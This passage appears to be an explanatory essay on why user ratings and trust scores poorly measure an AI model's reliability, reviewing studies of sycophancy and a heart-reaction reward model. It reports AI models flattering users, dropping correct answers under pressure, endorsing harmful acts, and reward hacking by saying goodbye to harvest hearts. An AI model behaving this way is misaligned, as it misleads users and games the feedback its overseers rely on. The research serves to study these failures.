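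Lee and See's definition ties trust to situations in which a person is uncertain of the outcome and has something to lose. By this definition, a user's satisfaction with a birthday poem is almost no evidence of trust, because the user had little to lose if the poem was bad.

Trust and reliance are good only when the system deserves them. Users who trust a system too much act on its mistakes, and those who trust it too little miss out on help. Calibrated trust avoids both errors, and it includes distrust of systems that deserve it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on people's interaction with AI measure distrust.

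Another invented example shows how much acceptance and good judgement can differ. Assistants A and B each give 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and users decide whether to accept each one.

| | Users of A | Users of B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 18 |
| All answers accepted | 74 | 96 |
| Right answers rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 16 | 2 |
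| Correct decisions | 86 | 80 |

A decision is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. A's users decide correctly more often than B's, although they accept fewer answers. B's users are right 80 times, the same as someone who accepted every answer without reading it. If users are satisfied with the answers they accept and dissatisfied with the rest, B's satisfaction score is 96% and A's is 74%. B would probably score higher on a questionnaire too, since its users have had fewer occasions to doubt it.

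Accepting a wrong answer may do more or less harm than rejecting a right one. If rejecting a right answer does one unit of harm, for the time a user loses by looking elsewhere, and accepting a wrong answer does c units, then the total harm is 10 + 4c for A's users and 2 + 18c for B's. B is the better assistant only if c is below about 0.57. That may hold for a list of possible café names, where a bad suggestion does no harm. For advice on a lease, c could easily be 10, and the total would be 50 units for A's users and 182 for B's.

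B's users might even judge correctly that the assistant is right four times in five. But they wouldn't know which fifth of the answers to reject, so they may still accept nearly everything. To make the decisions A's users make, people need some sign of which answers are doubtful, such as a source they can open or a statement from the assistant that it is unsure.

Explanations are often meant to provide such a sign, but they can fail in a way that a trust score hides. Suppose the developer of A adds a fluent explanation to every answer, right or wrong, and users then accept answers at B's rates. Researchers who measured only trust would probably count this as a success, even though users would make six more wrong decisions in every hundred. Scharowski and colleagues therefore favour a stricter goal for research on explanations, to raise trust in systems that deserve it and distrust in systems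 that don't.

### When people know how the advice turned out

Trust in an AI system can closely follow its performance when people learn how well it performed. McGrath and colleagues had 270 people in the United States each read a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant that helps customers choose a phone plan, or an app for medical diagnosis. Each story had two versions. In one version of the phone story, the reader had previously chosen the plan the assistant recommended most highly and was happy with it. In the other, that plan had poor reception, too little data and a six-month contract.

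Readers of the favourable versions reported more trust on the 12-item questionnaire, by 1.6 standard deviations for the car and 1.9 for both the phone assistant and the medical app. These are very large effects for a study of this kind. Trust scores predicted whether readers intended to follow the system's next recommendation. When McGrath and colleagues included these scores in the analysis, neither the version of the story nor the reader's age, gender, education or general tendency to trust significantly predicted this intention.

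The result for the medical app is less reassuring than it may look, because readers learned from the stories how the system had performed. A patient who gets a wrong answer from a real app may not find out for months. The experiment shows that questionnaire scores reflect failures people know about, but it didn't test how people rate an app whose failures they haven't discovered.

Another phone story, written to test trust in a system's honesty, shows the difference. The assistant lists plans from paying providers first and leaves the best plans on the second page. The reader is told this, but the customer in the story isn't, and she pays more than she needed to. A real customer would see a reasonable plan at the top, choose it and perhaps rate the assistant highly.

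Trust scores also vary with the person who gives them. When the system in the story had performed well, people with a stronger general tendency to trust machines gave it higher scores. An assistant's trust score could therefore rise because its new users trust machines more readily, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

### A more accurate assistant that users trusted less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy, satisfaction and reported trust for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The versions, which they call personas, had different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The objective persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona had to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently. The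 hard-sycophantic persona had to agree even against its own knowledge. The baseline received no such instructions.

They first ran the four personas through existing tests without human participants. On MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, the personas scored about the same. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong or different answer, and the accuracy of the personas' final answers varied widely. Two other tests measured how often a persona accepted the assumptions in a user's question and how often it told each side of a conflict that they were not at fault.

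| Persona | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Accepts user's assumptions | Clears both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

The size of the difference depends on how hard the user pushes. In a milder test, where the user only questioned the first answer, the objective persona wrongly changed its answer in 4.2% of cases and the hard-sycophantic persona in 15.4%.

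Naveed and Fain then recruited 200 people to discuss three contested topics with one of the personas. The topics were content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a five-point scale, including "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM" and, directly after it, "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation".

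The objective persona scored lower than the baseline on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26), and both differences were statistically significant. Participants also rated it below each of the other three on satisfaction and respect. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline on trust, satisfaction or respect. This may be because the baseline was already very agreeable. It sided with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of cases on tests where a neutral model would do so half the time.

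Satisfaction and reported trust moved together here, so a developer with only the satisfaction scores could have guessed which of these two personas people would say they trusted more. Some of this agreement may come from the form, which placed the two statements next to each other and used the same scale for both. A general impression of the conversation could also have influenced both answers. The form measured trust with a single item, which Scharowski and colleagues advise against.

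It is harder to conclude that participants misjudged the objective persona, because they never saw it stick to a correct answer under pressure. The accuracy tests were separate from the conversations. The discussion topics also had no established correct answers, so a participant who trusted the persona less wasn't necessarily wrong about anything she had seen. Naveed and Fain point out that their result doesn't mean people knowingly preferred incorrect answers. It does show that the ratings did not reflect the persona's large advantage in reliability, which participants could not see in their conversations.

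The personas also differed in tone. The objective persona was prompted to be brief and omit unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic ones were prompted to be warm, so participants may have rated the objective persona lower because of its tone rather than its disagreement. A version that disagreed just as often but more warmly might have scored better, but the study didn't include one.

In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. An automatic grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.3 points on average, but final quality did not differ significantly between personas, so the objective persona's independence brought no measurable benefit. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the emails may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

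One result from the discussions suggests that users may resent something useful. Participants became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline. Losing confidence would be an improvement for overconfident participants, but on contested topics nobody can say which participants were overconfident. The evidence for an overall difference among the four personas also fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

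### When flattery lowers trust

Users' trust in an assistant does not simply rise with how much it agrees with them. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people read about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI model's reply to the person involved. The replies had five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. If the café owner had quarrelled with a business partner over opening hours, for example, a critical reply would question her account, an affirmative one would call her frustration understandable without fully taking her side, and a hyper-sycophantic one would glorify her.

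The 501 valid participants for the private conflicts and 502 for the work conflicts rated how trustworthy, honest and reliable the assistant seemed on a seven-point scale. Trust rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for both levels of sycophantic reply. Perceived competence followed the same pattern. The decline was clearest for conflicts at work and for disagreements about tasks, where participants may have wanted analysis more than comfort.

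Readers easily recognised flattery, but it changed their trust only modestly. The F statistic, which compares the differences between levels of validation with the variation within each level, was 749 for perceived sycophancy and 61 for trust.

A thumbs-up may reflect perceived warmth more than trust, and the two did not always move together. In private conflicts about relationships, warmth rose again at the hyper-sycophantic level, while trust in private conflicts still declined under strong flattery. A score that measured warmth would have favoured the most flattering replies in conversations where people are likely to want support.

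Yu and Rau found that strong flattery reduced trust, whereas participants in Naveed and Fain's study did not trust the hard-sycophantic persona significantly less than the baseline. The difference in method may explain this. Yu and Rau's participants read constructed replies about a written scenario instead of having their own conversations. They also answered a question about whether the assistant was siding with the user just to please them, which may have made them more suspicious. Naveed and Fain's participants were discussing their own opinions, and praise for one's own opinion may be harder to recognise as flattery. Naveed and Fain also cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic replies. Together, the studies suggest that people distrust flattery when they notice it, but they don't establish how often users notice it in ordinary use.

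### When satisfaction is evidence of trust

Satisfaction is most informative about trust when users can check an answer and soon see the results of acting on it. A programmer who asks for a short function can run it within a minute. If it fails, she is likely to be dissatisfied and to check the next one more carefully, so her satisfaction and trust both respond to the quality of the code. But they respond only to what she tests. The code may run correctly and still contain a security hole, in which case she will be satisfied with it until someone finds the hole.

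The phone plan in McGrath and colleagues' story is a less favourable case. The customer can't check the reception while she reads the recommendation, but she will find out what it's like within days. A rating she gives immediately reflects how convincing the recommendation was, while a rating a month later would also reflect how good the recommendation was.

With the café plan or a medical question, the user may be unable to check the answer. The result may take months, and by then many other causes will have contributed to it. Her satisfaction can still predict her answers on a trust questionnaire, as it seemed to in Naveed and Fain's discussions, but it is poor evidence that her trust is calibrated. Yu and Rau cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic assistants made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions, even when they did not clearly recognise the excessive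 agreement. A user who does not clearly recognise it has no reason to lower her rating or her trust.

Trust also affects which questions people ask, so satisfaction ratings can rise as trust falls. Suppose the café owner catches a serious mistake in a budget the assistant prepared and stops asking it about money. She keeps using it to write menus and reply to reviews, which it does well. Her share of positive ratings goes up because the data no longer include the questions on which she distrusts the assistant.

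## Why agreeable answers are rated higher

People who rate or compare answers tend to favour those that agree with the user. The available studies measure this preference better than they separate its possible causes. The user may already believe the claim, so an answer that agrees with it looks correct to her. Agreement may also protect her self-image or spare her the effort of arguing and reconsidering. She may be unable to see the error in an agreeable answer, and she usually rates it before its consequences appear.

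### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the preference in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

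P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a sum of 0 into a probability of 50%. A weight of 0.24 would raise the probability to 56%, which is about the largest effect of any single feature.

Crowdworkers preferred replies that matched the user's stated or implied views, and this was consistently one of the strongest predictors of their choices. They also preferred truthful replies, so being false counted against a reply even when it agreed with the user. A model using 23 features of the replies, including these two, correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

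This analysis doesn't show whether raters favour unjustified agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* addresses that question by labelling the user's claims as well as the replies. A language model graded each reply from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The two replies were equally agreeable in the rest. The table gives the corresponding gap for votes on Arena and for Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

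| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall gap is harmless because raters should prefer agreement with valid factual claims. But the 23.4-point gap on Arena for invalid claims about morals or relationships is worrying. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers showed little preference for agreement with such claims, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

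Arena's voters write their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. People may judge a reply more leniently when it sides with them personally, which would explain the difference on invalid moral claims. But the three datasets also differ in their models, topics and instructions, so the comparison can't establish that.

### Advice about a quarrel

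*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) tested the preference for agreeable answers experimentally. It first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, the models' rate was 48% higher than the human rate of 39%. The models also endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and in 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

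Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". They don't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On the advice questions, a relative increase of 48% would put the models at about 58%, while a difference of 48 points would put them at 87%. Percentage points are much more likely, because the bars in the results chart are labelled with the difference from the human rate, and those differences (48, 51 and 47) average about 49. A relative increase also can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

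The rate covers only replies that explicitly affirm the user's action or explicitly decline to, so even a rate of 87% would not mean that 87% of all answers endorse the user. A typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). These people may be more willing than most to tell a stranger she is wrong.

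The three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed for a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants were told a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant over eight rounds. The sycophantic assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

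The table shows the difference that the sycophantic replies made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
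| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and their intention to return rose by about 13%. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 10 to 28%. When they wrote a letter to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. A developer who saw only the quality ratings would have chosen the sycophantic assistant, even though it left people less willing to repair the relationship.

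Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the replies at random, so the difference in ratings must come from the replies. But they compared sycophantic replies only with disapproving ones, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for agreement. A neutral reply might have scored as well as the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

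Naveed and Fain's objective persona was both brisk and independent, so either trait could have caused its low ratings. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues helps to explain the result because it varied tone and sycophancy separately. The content of the reply affected its rated quality and users' intention to return, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either. Tone did affect trust in the adviser's integrity, which sycophancy raised less when the reply sounded human.

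### What the user believes and what she can check

A user can have good reason to prefer agreement even if she isn't vain. Suppose she is 80% sure of something and can't check it. One answer agrees with her, another contradicts her, and neither gives a reason. If she wants to reward accuracy, she should rate the agreeing answer higher, because she thinks it has an 80% chance of being right. If she is as reliable as she believes, she will reward the correct answer in four out of five such cases and mark down the answer that would have corrected her in the other.

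*From Preference Data to Personalization* offers some indirect support for this explanation. Raters preferred agreeable replies more strongly when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement. Such messages may come from people with firm beliefs, but may equally come from people who would be hurt by a correction.

Raters with no stake in a claim can also favour a false answer, so belief can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. One reply agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained the error. The crowdworkers had not made the claim, and they had no internet access or fact-checking tools. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

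How well a correction is written also affects its score. Sharma and colleagues scored the same kinds of reply with the reward model used to train Claude 2. For 95% of the misconceptions, the sycophantic reply scored higher than a correction with no explanation. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts.

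An error the user has missed and a belief the user holds firmly call for different remedies. If the café owner doesn't realize that six months of rent is too small a reserve, an answer that works through wages, stock and insurance may change her mind and earn a good rating. If she is already certain that her plan is sound, she may still think the answer is wrong, despite the extra detail.

### Self-image, ease and feeling understood

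Criticism of a plan is partly criticism of the person who made it, and people can dislike that even when they suspect it is fair. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports an account from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager. He said that sycophancy was deliberately trained into a model after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality, though this is only one person's account.

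Experiments give mixed evidence on whether agreement improves people's view of themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which people who had talked to agreeable models rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind after three weeks of conversations in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). Neither result rules out the possibility that agreement protects a user's self-image without raising it.

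Ibrahim and colleagues also compared sycophantic replies with neutral ones, which Cheng and colleagues did not. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic assistant scored higher for recognising the user's strengths (by 0.73 standard deviations), for understanding and care (0.54), and for giving confidence about what to do next (0.39). It did not score significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. So people value agreement itself, not just the absence of criticism, and they value it for reasons other than information.

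In another experiment, 500 participants each described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three assistants, labelled A, B and C in random order. The sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views, another stayed neutral, and the third questioned the user's reasoning. Participants then picked the assistant they would most want to continue talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a significant difference.

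Participants also gave reasons for their choice:

- People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than either other group to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to.
- People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice.
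- People who chose the neutral assistant had no reason that set them apart in the reported comparisons, except that they were less likely than the sycophantic group to say it understood them best.
- The three groups were about equally likely to say that their assistant gave the most useful advice.

Users' preference for easy conversations is consistent with the idea that disagreement takes effort. A user who is told that her plan has a flaw has to work out whether the criticism is right and then defend or change the plan, whereas she could move on to the next step if she were told the plan was sound. But none of these studies measured that effort directly, and "easiest to talk to" could also mean friendly or clear. The evidence that effort is a separate cause is therefore weaker than the evidence that people like to feel understood.

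The choice study has its own limits. Each conversation had only three turns, and people choosing a partner for further conversation may apply a different standard from people rating an answer. To make the neutral assistant, Ibrahim and colleagues also had a language model remove validating language from the assistant's replies, which may have removed ordinary kindness along with unwarranted agreement.

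The reasons people gave suggest that comparing assistants helps them notice sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, each participant used only one adviser, and people often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the choice study, people tried all three styles before choosing, and objectivity was one reason they gave for choosing the challenging assistant.

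### Ratings that come before the consequences

The café owner rates the advice a year before she learns whether the café will survive. *Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on what happens when consequences arrive sooner. Anthropic's researchers used thumbs ratings of Claude to look for conversations that could weaken a user's own judgement, such as those where the assistant confirms a false belief, makes a moral judgement for the user, or takes over a decision that depends on the user's values. In one common pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent the assistant's text almost unchanged.

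Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall.

In conversations where the harm had apparently already happened, the share of positive ratings was still above average for false beliefs, but well below average for regretted actions and for moral judgements that weren't really the user's own. Timing could explain this difference. A user who sends an ex-partner a message drafted by Claude may get an angry answer within the hour and return to the conversation to say that she regrets it. By the time she rates the conversation, she knows how the advice turned out. A user who has come to believe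 that her neighbours are spying on her may never find out that she is wrong. In the cases that the researchers summarised, most users with false beliefs went on believing them. Ratings seem to register consequences that are quick and obvious to the user, but not slower ones, such as a café failing after a year.

The harmful replies may plausibly have caused the higher ratings, but the study is correlational, so it can't show that they did. People who let an assistant make their decisions may already like it and give it more thumbs-up whatever it writes. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated replies that encouraged them to use their own judgement. Anthropic's researchers found the pattern in all subject areas, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain it, but differences between users still could.

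The way the researchers identified cases may also exaggerate the contrast. One reason is that they looked for expressions of regret. Another is that users who had adopted false beliefs often revealed it with phrases such as "you've opened my eyes", and someone who writes that is likely to be pleased with the conversation.

Another experiment in *Who's in Charge?* used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model scored up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore did not show the preference for such replies that the thumbs ratings seem to show, though it also did little to discourage them. Because its training included more than users' approval, the result does not show which replies users themselves would have chosen.

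Waiting longer may not be enough if users don't connect the harm with the assistant. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, those assigned to an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times. Users of the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral version did. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and came from an exploratory measure. But users who become slightly less satisfied with other people have no obvious reason to rate their assistant lower.

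### When agreement deserves a good rating

Users reward agreement only up to a point. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the withdrawn version of GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". Yu and Rau found that readers trusted strongly flattering replies less than mildly affirming ones. In Community Alignment, annotators tended to reject replies that validated unsupported claims people made about themselves, by a margin of 7.7 points. Crude flattery can therefore lower a rating, and agreement is most likely to raise one when the user takes it for an honest opinion.

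Warmth can be part of a good answer. Someone whose café has just closed may need sympathy before an analysis of her accounts, and a high rating for a sympathetic reply then accurately reflects that it helped. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people look for such support more from friends and family than from AI, but it can still have value when it comes from an assistant. The assistant can also sympathize without saying that the closure was the landlord's fault.

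Given Cheng and colleagues' result on tone, a developer can probably make an assistant more or less warm without changing its ratings much. Developers therefore can't count on a warm tone to win back the points an assistant loses by disagreeing.

Agreement is also often correct, and an answer that contradicts a user who is right deserves a low rating. A high rating for agreement is evidence of a problem only if the same user would have rated an agreeable but wrong answer as highly.

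### Changing only the user's view

A test can separate much sycophancy from justified agreement. The tester changes only the view the user expresses and checks whether the assistant's assessment changes. In the café case, one version of the prompt would give the rent, savings and expected sales without comment. Another would add that the user loves the plan, and a third that she dislikes it. The tone of the replies may reasonably differ, but the judgement of whether six months of rent is enough should not change.

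Sharma and colleagues used this method on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They asked models for comments on the same text with and without sentences such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". One argument explained why the sun looks white from space. Claude 2's comments described it as a strong scientific argument when the user liked it, and as resting on a flawed premise when she didn't. The argument was identical, so at least one assessment had to be wrong. The models in that study are now old, but the same method can be used on newer ones.

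A user's opinion is sometimes evidence, which complicates the test. If she says she thinks the street gets busy at lunchtime, a sensible adviser may become more optimistic about the café. *BASIL* (2025) deals with this by comparing three versions of a prompt: one that states no belief, one that attributes the belief to a third party, and one that attributes it to the user.

Suppose an assistant estimates the café's chance of surviving two years at 40% when the prompt includes no one's opinion, 45% when it mentions that an acquaintance believes in the plan, and 60% when the user says she believes in it herself. The first five points of the increase may be a reasonable response to another person's opinion, but the other 15 appear only because the opinion is the user's own. Some of those 15 points could still be justified if she knows more about the business than the acquaintance does, so the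 tester should describe both people as equally knowledgeable. *BASIL* also checks whether the assistant's change of belief is rational given the evidence, which comparing the three answers alone can't show.

Developers could apply the same idea to ratings. They could randomly assign people to imagine being either the hopeful café owner or a friend she has asked for a loan, then show everyone the same reply, which says that the café needs a larger reserve. If 50% of the owners and 80% of the friends gave it a thumbs-up, the 30-point difference would come from the raters' position, including what each wanted to hear, because both groups read the same reply.

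The test misses an assistant that approves of everything. Such an assistant calls the café plan sound whether the user loves the plan or hates it, so its assessment never changes and it passes. To catch this, the tester needs to use plans that are known to be bad, such as one whose figures don't add up, and check whether the assistant says they are bad.

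## How ratings are turned into a training reward

A developer who wants to train on ratings needs scores for answers that no user has seen, because the model writes new ones throughout training. Developers usually get these scores from a user signal model trained on logged reactions. Han and colleagues describe the whole process for Meta's general assistant, with heart reactions as the signal.

### Predicting hearts

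Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were linked to a slightly better chance that a user would come back. When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of a user staying into the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

The team then collected a million of the assistant's messages, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They labelled a message 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise. Most people never react, so a 0 doesn't mean the user disliked the message.

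Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so a classifier trained on a random sample could be right about 99.9% of the time by predicting that nobody ever leaves one. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%, which inflates the predicted chance of a heart. If the team sampled at random among messages with hearts and among those without, a prediction of 10% corresponds to about 0.1% in live use, and 50% to about 0.9%. The ranking of the messages stays the same, and the later training relies on that ranking.

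The classifier is a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, altered to produce a single number u instead of text. The logistic function σ turns u into a probability. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, which Nie and colleagues write out for their own user signal models:

loss = −[s × log σ(u) + (1 − s) × log(1 − σ(u))].

Here s is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if she didn't, so only one of the two terms counts for any message. Suppose the classifier gives a message a 10% chance of a heart. If the user left one, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. If she didn't, it is −log 0.9, or 0.11. The loss is largest for confident mistakes, and over many similar messages it is lowest when the prediction equals the share that received hearts. The classifier can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict hearts, whether it is a clear explanation, a cheerful tone or the word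 "bye".

On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier gave a message with a heart a higher score than one without in about 85% of random pairs. But those messages came from different conversations, and training requires comparing answers to the same prompt. To test whether a classifier trained on single answers could also do this, Han and colleagues took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it. The resulting classifier picked the preferred answer only about 3% less accurately than a reward model trained on the pairs. The result is encouraging, but the labels came from annotators who had compared two answers, while a user who leaves a heart has usually seen only one.

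The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Users tended to leave hearts on factual answers that seemed correct to them, but a convincing mistake would get a heart too. Han and colleagues concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for improving tone or style. The classifier also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the data helped only slightly, so the team kept them and relied on a separate safety reward.

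### Combining hearts with helpfulness and safety

Han and colleagues started from a larger Llama 3 that could already follow instructions and trained it with three reward models. One predicted which answer annotators would find more helpful, another detected unsafe answers, and the third was the heart classifier. For each prompt, the language model generated four answers, a reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. They repeated this for roughly 10,000 steps.

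Each reward model scored only the answers to its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model therefore didn't score answers to the heart prompts, and those answers could earn a high reward by sounding warm. Training on the other prompts had to offset any harm this did.

A model that pursues a score without restraint can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the general form that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues give in *KTO* (2024), training maximises

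average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one. For each answer the new model writes, we divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the old one and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The coefficient β sets how much the divergence lowers the reward. The penalty applies to every kind of change, so it restrains useful corrections as much as empty compliments.

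The training reward for all three versions of the assistant gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Only the weight on hearts differed. Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from heart classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
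| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The classifier's average score rose by 18% and 33%, so it correctly predicted that live hearts would increase but somewhat overestimated by how much.

The smaller increase is less certain than it looks. In a million prompts, a rise of 9.7% means 1,097 hearts instead of 1,000. The reported 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, calculated as if each prompt were an independent trial. But the team randomised users, not prompts, and one user may leave dozens of hearts. If this clustering made the variance 17% larger than calculated, the 9.7% increase would no longer be statistically significant. The variance would have to be about nine times as large as calculated for the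 28% increase to lose significance.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. A score learned from comparisons has no natural zero, so the differences between scores are more informative than these percentages. If the scores are still on the scale the helpfulness model was trained on, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. Safety violations also rose slightly in both versions, so the paper's claim to have gained 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is overstated.

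### Why the assistant said goodbye

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Both versions trained on hearts also ended answers with a question about half as often as the baseline did.

The models also said goodbye more often. The aggressive version answered a user who was typing gibberish with one farewell after another. Han and colleagues list no visible reward hacking for the moderate version, but in one of their examples from that version, a user greets the assistant partway through a conversation, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes her a wonderful day.

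Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that does not serve the purpose it was chosen for. In this case, users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The user's decision to leave led to both the goodbye and the heart. But the training data contained only the text and the heart, so the classifier scored goodbyes higher wherever they appeared. Training on that score made goodbyes more common, even in conversations the user did not want to end.

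The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28%. If each additional "bye" message still had twice the usual chance of a heart (0.2% instead of 0.1%), the aggressive version's extra 2.1 or so such messages per hundred would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Much of the rest presumably came from the cheerful tone, which is harder to call a hack because some users may have preferred it. Developers have no measure of when cheerfulness stops being useful that is as simple as counting the word "bye".

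### Using ratings only to choose examples

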